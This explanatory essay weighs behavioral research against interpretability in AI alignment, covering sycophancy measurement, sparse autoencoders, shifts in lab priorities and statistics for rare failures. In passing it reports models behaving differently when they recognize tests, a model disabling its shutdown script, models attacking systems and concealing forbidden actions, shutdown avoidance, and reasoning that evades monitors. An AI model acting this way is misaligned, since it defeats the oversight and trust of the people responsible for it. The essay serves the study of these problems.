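# Behavioral generalization science or representation-level theory: where alignment research should invest

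## The two research programs and the choice between them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. It currently focuses mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers study these models in two broad ways.

Behavioral generalization science is the study of how training determines a model's behavior on inputs outside the training data. Researchers test models, train some with deliberate flaws (called model organisms) and trace behaviors back to training examples. A representation-level theory explains a model's behavior in terms of what its internal states encode and how the network computes them. Neither name is standard, and most work toward a representation-level theory is called mechanistic interpretability. Both programs draw on the same researchers, computing time and money, so anyone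 who funds or hires for alignment research has to decide how much each should get.

### How training produces a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called a neural network, that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its developers use deep learning rather than writing the rules by which it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the network processes examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve its performance.

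During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. It picks up grammar, facts and many styles of writing, but no settled manner of answering questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages for ChatGPT. OpenAI first applies supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an algorithm updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's final behavior.

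A reward signal can score only the responses a model writes during training. The model's behavior on requests unlike those it was trained on depends on how it generalizes, which both programs try to explain.

### What is inside the network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, with connections between them. The strength of each connection is called a weight, and weights stay fixed once training ends. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input, so activations are computed anew for every input. Those lists contain nearly everything the model has inferred about a conversation. But as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a person can't interpret the raw numbers by looking at them.

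Most leading models are transformers, in which each layer reads a running list of numbers for every token and adds something to it. According to Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires on the current input.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can describe, such as a compliment to the user. It is often a direction in the geometric sense. If an activation holds 4,000 numbers, we can treat it as a point in 4,000-dimensional space, and moving along a direction means changing those numbers in fixed proportions.

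Early work suggested that not every neuron matches one feature. The best-known counterexample, which Cammarata revisits in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list such "polysemantic" neurons among the reasons why a network does not divide neatly into its built-in components. Most current tools therefore look for directions. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The case against neurons weakened late in 2026, though few tools work with them so far. Cammarata now blames much of the apparent mixing on architectural problems in the early image model and on weak tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,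 Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers. White-box methods also use its activations or weights. Two common white-box tools are probes and steering vectors. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether a reply is flattering. A steering vector is a direction that they add to or subtract from activations to change what the model does.

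### One model that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them excessively, and it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including adding a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the update.

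A behavioral researcher looking at this model would ask which change in training produced the flattery and where else it will show up. Someone working toward a representation-level theory would ask what inside the network corresponds to flattery, and whether the same thing also makes the model agree with false claims. Both kinds of research now exist, carried out largely by the same people.

On the behavioral side, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of measurement that OpenAI lacked. Praise is hard to score because the right amount depends on who receives it. A five-year-old deserves some warmth for getting a sum right, but an engineer does not need to hear "Great work!" for the same thing. The method scores the praise in a response, P, sentence by sentence, and compares it with the praise the situation warrants, W. Warranted praise rises with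 V − E, where V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the quality expected from that user, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Excess praise is max(0, P − W), so a response with less praise than warranted scores zero. The method calculates excess separately for praise of the person, the process and the result, and the final score is a weighted sum of the three.

They found excessive praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of its responses on chemistry questions and in 41.9% on moral reasoning. Two veteran schoolteachers who labeled responses independently agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less with the researchers' labels (0.45 on average). The exact percentages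 therefore depend on a standard about which reasonable people differ, but the gap between chemistry and moral reasoning is probably too wide for that disagreement to explain.

The internal question had come up a year earlier. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, gave models arithmetic problems and simple factual questions together with a user's claimed answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They kept only the items that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance could not pass for sycophancy. For each of three behaviors (agreeing with a correct user, agreeing with a mistaken one, and praising the user) they computed a direction w:

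w = (average activation when the behavior is present) − (average activation when it is absent)

Researchers test whether an activation h carries the behavior by computing the dot product h · w, where a high value indicates that it does. They steer the model by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength.

In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated). The similarity dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly rose again from layer 30 onward. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout. Steering along any one of the three directions strongly changed the matching behavior and barely affected the other two.

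This adds to the behavioral evidence, because a reply that agrees with a correct user can be word for word the same as one that agrees with a mistaken user. A single overactive "agreement" feature would have been a natural guess at the cause. If that guess is wrong, training that stops a model from endorsing false claims may leave its flattery untouched. The praise in the experiments was artificial, since the researchers added compliments to the responses, but the behaviors were also separate in untemplated conversations of several turns.

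Neither paper can show whether the thumbs-up signal caused GPT-4o's behavior, because neither praise rates nor directions in a finished network identify a cause in training. Finding out would require retraining the model without that signal and comparing the results.

### Where the programs overlap

The border between the programs is blurred, and any budget that treats them as separate departments will misdescribe a good part of the work.

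Researchers usually need behavioral evidence both to build white-box tools and to check them. A probe or a steering vector needs labeled examples, so someone must first decide which texts are flattering, for instance. Vennemeyer and colleagues checked that their praise direction had the expected effect by running a classifier on the model's written output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a pair of language models, one to turn an activation into a text description and the other to turn the description back into the activation. This training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so when the method indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized some tests as tests without mentioning it, the researchers looked for corroboration from independent methods. In their case studies, these methods include varying the prompt, which is a black-box technique.

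Research on behavior also draws on the study of model internals. The 2026 paper on praise cites the earlier internal result as one reason to measure praise separately from agreement. Emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, is defined by behavior, but Shone and Dunlap study it by comparing each neuron of the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original.

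The two programs' stated aims overlap. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. By that definition, a representation-level theory that predicts nothing about behavior has failed. The programs differ in how they expect to reach these aims. Behavioral researchers expect to find usable regularities between training and behavior without examining the network's internals. Interpretability researchers expect those regularities to fail in the cases that matter most unless someone knows the mechanism.

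### The decision

Both programs already have staff, compute and money, so the choice is where adding more would most reduce the risk from misbehaving AI. A program can be worth its current budget and still be a poor place to add another researcher.

Nobody in the debate proposes ending either program, and the recent arguments are about how much to invest in each. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a full account of how a network computes its outputs, to pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose and judge work by its results on safety-relevant tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), which announced the move, grants that undirected basic science may yield the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it. Its advice is for the marginal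 researcher. Anthropic's team has made a similar move, described in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), and also keeps basic science among its priorities. Both teams still study model internals, so their change of course is weak evidence for moving money to behavioral research.

People, compute and money need not all go to the same kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them in runs of about 30 minutes on a single chip. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Eight hours is a short time for a person to do research, and the comparison covers only failures that have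 benchmarks. Still, it suggests that on well-measured problems, adding compute may now help more than adding a person. People would then be more useful working on failures that nobody measures yet, as was the case with sycophancy in OpenAI's release process in April 2025.

### Four criteria for comparing the bets

1. Which question would a result settle? A praise benchmark can establish how often a model flatters people in the situations it covers. A steering experiment can establish whether flattery and false agreement have separate controls. It is easy to credit either with an answer to the other's question, or to the question of what in the training was responsible.

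2. How strong would the evidence be? A probe that fires on flattering replies shows a correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes do not by themselves find the variables that cause the output. Interventions count for more, whether they change an activation or remove an ingredient from training. Test scores have a weakness of their own, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap": performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

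3. How long would it take? OpenAI finished the GPT-4o rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Research that needs a year cannot help with a decision like that one, though it might help with the next. Lindsey now favors work likely to matter at once or within 6 to 18 months, while Nanda and colleagues consider near-complete reverse engineering still far out of reach.

4. Would the result survive a change of model or architecture? Directions belong to one set of weights, and researchers have to compute them again for each new model. The pattern may last longer: Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same separation between agreement and praise in models from three developers, all of them transformers. Black-box methods carry over easily as long as the outputs stay informative, and that is now in some doubt. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier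 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a black-box monitor to read.

### The questions that safety decisions depend on

The criteria are useful only when applied to a particular question, because a method that answers one question well may be useless for another. Six questions matter most to the people who train, release and oversee these models.

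- How often does a model misbehave in real use? Developers need an estimate before release, from tests that the model may recognize as tests.
- Why did it misbehave in one particular case? After an incident, the right repair depends on whether the model misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them.
- Does it have an objective that it hides? Ordinary testing could miss one for as long as the model behaves well under observation.
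- What will the next round of training do to its behavior? OpenAI would have liked to know this in April 2025.
- Which training data caused a behavior? A developer who knew could remove or rewrite the examples and leave the rest of the training alone.
- Can anyone rule out hidden misbehavior altogether? This asks for far more than the other five, since a failure to find a problem is not proof that none exists.

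## Sparse autoencoders and the change of goals at interpretability groups, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 most hopes for a representation-level theory depended on the sparse autoencoder. By December 2026 the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped treating full understanding of a network as their main goal. For someone deciding where to assign the next researcher, it matters how much of that change came from the tool's poor results and how much from a belief that time is short.

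### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when the company's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found neurons that each responded to a mix of concepts. They used the term superposition for the way a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. This account may have overstated the mixing, but it shaped research in the following years.

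If concepts are directions rather than neurons, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for them without labels. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a much longer list of numbers:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

The autoencoder learns W and b, and σ turns negative or small values into zero. Each number in f(x) is a latent, and a latent "fires" when its value is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

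x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M

The directions d₁ to d_M are the dictionary, and c is a learned constant. An activation usually holds a few thousand numbers, while Google DeepMind's dictionaries had about 131,000 entries in some experiments. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that fire on x)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The rest is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Some versions penalize the size of the latents instead of the number that are active. Without a penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents at once, and no single latent would have to represent anything in particular. The penalty makes it use only a few, and researchers hoped that the most efficient way to do so would be to give each recurring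 concept its own latent. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a latent and labels it.

No part of this loss measures meaning, so an autoencoder can do well on it with latents that nobody can interpret. For example, the penalty depends only on the average firing rate, so it is the same whether all latents fire rarely or a few fire constantly and the rest almost never. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that constantly firing latents often seemed uninterpretable. Adding a penalty on the square of each latent's firing rate largely eliminated them and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

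### Why the method carried so much hope

The features researchers found with sparse autoencoders were subtler than any they had found in single neurons. Amodei mentions one for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" and another for musical genres that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. When the researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

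Sparse autoencoders appealed to safety researchers because they didn't require knowing in advance what to look for. A probe for deception needs labeled examples, whereas a complete dictionary of features might contain one for a kind of deception that nobody had thought to label. If the features were also the units in which the model computes, researchers could trace how they combine into circuits. For example, when a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Texas" feature before answering "Austin". Enough circuits of this kind would form a representation-level theory.

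Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had become so central that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in an early progress update, listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

The dictionaries were far from complete, though. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million features would be at most about 3% of them.

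### Google DeepMind's tests

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith and colleagues therefore compared SAEs with well-built alternatives on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They predicted that a probe reading only a few SAE latents would pick up the concept itself and ignore accidental patterns in the training data, so it would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe, which reads the whole activation.

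The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for instance by asking the model only to count the words. The 3,850 prompts in the unfamiliar set came from different sources and used different jailbreaks and ways of making alarming prompts harmless. All probes read activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model, mostly at layer 20.

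The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

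In another comparison, the team trained ordinary probes on the rebuilt activation x̂ instead of the original x. AUROC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set, which means misranking about one pair in 20 instead of at most one in 1,000. Part of the problem, then, was that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent that the model had computed.

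It is less clear why the sparse probes failed. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help much. Or the concepts might exist in the model, but the SAE learned them badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for bad learning in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. A lack of features to find can't explain that result, though artificial data may be harder or easier than a real network.

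One task on one model is weak evidence, and Smith and colleagues say that it would not have changed their plans by itself. They were worried by how rarely anyone had found a case where SAEs clearly beat simpler methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs in settings where they should have had an advantage and came to a similar conclusion. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". The improvements disappeared each time they worked hard on the baseline. The two studies share authors, so they should count for less than two independent ones.

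### What sparse autoencoders were still good for

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their own data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team doubts it would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless it had read through the data by hand. It removed such cues before the final comparison. This also helped the ordinary probes, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simpler methods.

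The Google DeepMind team later came to view SAEs as powerful for discovery, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, but thought a labeled dataset and a probe work better once they do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation. A month earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had introduced natural language autoencoders, which also need no labels and so compete with SAEs even for discovery.

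### Two opposite conclusions in the spring of 2025

Amodei published his essay a month after these results and called for much more investment in interpretability. He argues that developers can neither reliably predict harmful behavior nor rule it out, because a model's mechanisms come from training, not design. He considers testing from outside especially weak at detecting deception, and compares it to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. His proposed remedy is an "MRI for AI", a scan very likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to address the problems they found, and scan it again.

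Amodei writes that he would "bet strongly" on such a scan within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The evidence in the essay is thinner than these dates suggest. It consists largely of circuits and thirty million labeled features, which do not measure how often a scan would catch a deceptive model. The essay also describes an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a flaw that another team had planted in a model. Amodei grants that a gap remains between this work and practical use.

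Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in May, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave because of "a flawed foundational assumption", that one can understand a large network from the bottom up by identifying its small parts and how they fit together. They think researchers do better to study complex systems, including AI models, from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns. The team at Google DeepMind had deprioritized SAEs, as the edition of the essay on the AI Frontiers website states. The newsletter edition overstates this in its opening, which says that Google DeepMind had deprioritized mechanistic interpretability.

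Google DeepMind's experiment supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view of dictionaries, but it doesn't count against studying model internals, because the detector that worked almost perfectly was a probe on the model's activations. The probe was top-down in their sense, since researchers decided what to look for and then found a direction for it. The claim that such research "failed to provide insight" also became harder to defend within months, when Anthropic used a steering vector to expose misbehavior that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not shown in tests it recognized as tests.

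The Google DeepMind team later proposed a view between the two. Networks seem to have some readable structure that drives the main features of their behavior, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Most successes so far concern the readable structure. If this view is right, something like Amodei's scan could work for problems that show up in that structure, but a complete account of the network would remain out of reach.

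### Google DeepMind's new rules

The team announced its general change of direction in December 2025, partly because models had changed. Researchers had theorized for years about models that behave differently when they recognize a test, but had hardly observed this behavior before 2025. Now they could study it in real systems. But the team judged that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps in complex environments. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes this line to help explain why the public reports on a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 contain no analysis of the model's internals.

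The team had also come to doubt its way of measuring progress. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much it mattered that the error was lower if it was still above zero. Larger dictionaries kept capturing new concepts that smaller ones had left in their error. Nanda and colleagues think that they made serious tactical mistakes in this period and that they learned far more from tests like the one on harmful intent.

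The team now organizes projects around proxy tasks. Each project starts from a "North Star", the real goal, such as knowing whether an apparently misaligned action has an innocent explanation. Since that goal mostly concerns future models, the researchers choose a measurable task on current models as a proxy. Success on a good proxy task would change their minds about how much progress they have made toward the goal. A benchmark is a poor proxy if a lie detector could do very well on it by only catching models that write "I should lie now", because that detector would miss any competent liar. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how success on a proxy could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, and to replace the proxy when that happens.

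The rule on methods is to try the simplest first, which means spending a few days on prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, and probes before using anything elaborate. When one team investigated a model that had disabled its own shutdown script, it found the answer by reading the model's reasoning and rewording the prompt, without examining any activations. The team admits it was biased toward fancy techniques, but it would still welcome a complicated method that demonstrably works where simple ones have failed.

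The team limits the time for projects that start from curiosity, aiming to know within about two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers can follow their interests freely during that time, but should stop every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end, they should show that their insight lets them do, or at least predict, something they can check. They may extend the period once. Work with slower feedback, such as designing new architectures, gets longer.

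Nanda and colleagues' central claim is that task-based work is the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability, given today's models and the real possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) arrives fairly soon. They do not say that ambitious reverse engineering is useless or should stop, and they say they cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment. They find it hard to tell whether the area is overcrowded, and members of the team disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do.

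### Anthropic's update of December 2026

The ambitious program had been based mainly at Anthropic. Lindsey says the team's long-term aim was to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking the networks into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey reported that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, toward a horizon of at most 18 months. The team also studies what it calls model cognition at several levels of abstraction, so its basic research no longer has to start from the smallest parts.

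The goals changed largely because Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behavior, to catch it during training and use, and to anticipate what training will do. Claude and other models have attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking", and the public needs an explanation of the causes that it can understand. Black-box monitoring may also be getting less effective. Lindsey cites the change in Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

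Google DeepMind's team became more willing to use black-box methods because they often worked, while Anthropic's team wants better white-box monitoring because it expects black-box methods to get worse. A funder choosing between the two programs could accept both arguments, since reading a model's reasoning is easy and effective now but may not stay that way.

Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 still formally stands. Anthropic does not need a full account of any network to meet it, and the new priorities are arguably a more direct route than the old ones. But the date is now close, and nothing in the reasons Lindsey gives suggests that Anthropic can detect most problems reliably yet.

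### Groups that kept a long-term goal

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, is still pursuing an ambitious goal. Winer (2026) gives a personal account of the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would monitor training, detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to improve a mechanistic estimator, which predicts a model's behavior from its internal computation instead of by running it on many samples. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, the estimator would calculate a probability of catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that probability.

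If a model fails catastrophically once in a billion uses, a million test runs have about a 0.1% chance of showing the failure. ARC hopes to estimate such a probability without observing a single failure. The plan is long-term and uncertain because it depends on estimators that ARC is still trying to develop for a wide range of computations. It does not depend on SAEs or on whether a person can read a network's features, so the results against SAEs are barely relevant to it.

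Some researchers still defend full human understanding as a goal, including Leo Gao, who has worked on networks trained to have very few connections.

### What the changes of direction are evidence of

The two announcements are better evidence about what one more researcher can achieve before a deadline than about whether anyone can fully understand a neural network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research program has a 50% chance of succeeding eventually but only a 5% chance within three years. Someone who expects dangerous systems in three years will value it a tenth as much as someone without a deadline, even though they agree on every fact about the research.

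In the essay, Amodei expected the scan between 2030 and 2035, and extremely capable AI perhaps as soon as 2026 or 2027. He concluded that the field must speed up and that governments should use export controls to gain a year or two. But if his forecast was about right, even an optimist about interpretability had reason to look for tools that would be ready sooner.

The two teams also read and advise each other, so their moving in the same direction within a year is weaker evidence than two independent conclusions would be. Google DeepMind's announcement uses the work of Lindsey's team as its opening example and thanks Lindsey for comments on a draft. Still, both teams had spent years on the ambitious program and had good reason to want it to succeed, so their change of mind deserves some weight.

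The technical results are evidence against the feasibility of one method, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They give funders good reason not to pay for another SAE whose main selling point is lower reconstruction error, but much less reason to reject a different approach to full understanding. They give no reason to abandon probes, which performed better than expected in the same experiments.

### Whether judging by tasks crowds out understanding

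A probe can detect harmful intent almost perfectly without explaining how the model recognizes it. If careers and funding depend on detection scores, researchers may stop trying to find out. High scores can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues point out that a steering vector meant to suppress a model's awareness of being tested might also contain concepts related to misbehavior, and so cause the misbehavior it seems to reveal. They don't believe this happened in Anthropic's case, but checking would require looking beyond the score.

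This is a fair warning, though it wrongly assumes that interpretability was free of such pressures before. Researchers were already competing to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They could learn little from this metric about whether they understood anything, and even less about safety.

A proxy task can also test understanding directly. A researcher who claims to know how a mechanism works can predict the effect of intervening on it, then run the experiment. In an auditing game, investigators search for a flaw that others have planted in a model, which tests whether they can work out what is going on inside it. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's team explores a question freely until it has an explanation, and uses objective tasks mainly to validate the result. They consider the team unusually successful at this, and warn that most researchers should not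 expect to do as well with so few constraints.

The objection is stronger for problems that today's models do not have yet. For example, future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Nanda and colleagues consider detecting deception in such models extremely important, but they are too unsure what the models will look like to study the problem productively now. Theoretical work like ARC's does not fit a two-week limit either. For such projects, a funder can reasonably stop requiring a safety application but still require a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. ARC's estimators can meet this requirement because researchers can compare the estimates with the actual failure rate on small networks, where failures are common enough to count.

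## What test results show about behavior in real use

Developers want to know how often a model will misbehave in real use, but an evaluation measures how often it misbehaves on tests. Estimating the first rate from the second requires statistics that researchers understand well. It also requires assuming that the tests resemble real use, and that assumption has become much harder to defend since 2025.

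### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate p, and a developer runs n independent tests. Each test has a 1 − p chance of coming out clean, so the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a clean run would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore the one for which

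(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A developer who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail as often as 3 times in 10,000, which at 10 million uses a day would mean 3,000 failures daily. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure. A rate of 3,000 failures a day would be an excellent result if the failure is excessive praise, but a disaster if it is help with biological weapons.

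The tests also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is the developer's published report on the model. It describes a test suite made up of many similar variants of three scenarios, meant to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. If a model treats all variants of a scenario alike, n is closer to three than to the number of prompts, and the exact formula then allows a failure rate of up to 63%.

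Graders can also miss failures. NIST, the US standards institute, searched old test transcripts for cheating with an automated review tool and had people check every case the tool flagged. It warns that the tool may have missed some cases. If graders notice a fraction d of the failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(nd), so missing half the failures doubles the bound.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

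Running 30 million careful tests for every kind of failure is impractical. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer one time in a thousand. They therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behavior, instead of recording a pass or a fail.

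Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries most likely to produce unwanted behavior. The more queries a model receives, the more likely it is to meet one worse than any in the test set. Researchers have used extreme-value theory to forecast how much worse. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

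They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together near zero. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line once ψ is high enough:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds is the point where S equals 1/n, which gives

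Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting back to a probability, the forecast for the worst of n queries is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor, where p is the worst query's chance of producing a harmful answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that this chance is 10⁻⁸ for the worst of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A developer who sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the forecast for a deployment a hundred times larger is that some query would get a harmful answer about one time in ten.

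To check the method, the researchers took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each, all trying to get instructions for making the substance. They fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which have had only pretraining. In most experiments, the behavior they forecast was producing one specific harmful text, because researchers can read its probability directly from the model without sampling thousands of responses.

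The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimates give developers false confidence. Forecasts improved with larger evaluation sets, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

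The method did better in a smaller but more realistic experiment, where its average error was a factor of about 1.5. The researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword.

Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, such as avoiding a shutdown, across 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model). The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the evaluation set had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is the case a developer most needs to forecast. The simpler method was off by 18 points in that case. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

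An estimate this rough is good enough for deciding whether a model needs another safeguard before release, but not for certifying that a catastrophic failure will never happen. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, so a forecast for billions of queries assumes that the same line continues far beyond the tested range. The test and deployment queries also came from the same generator, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

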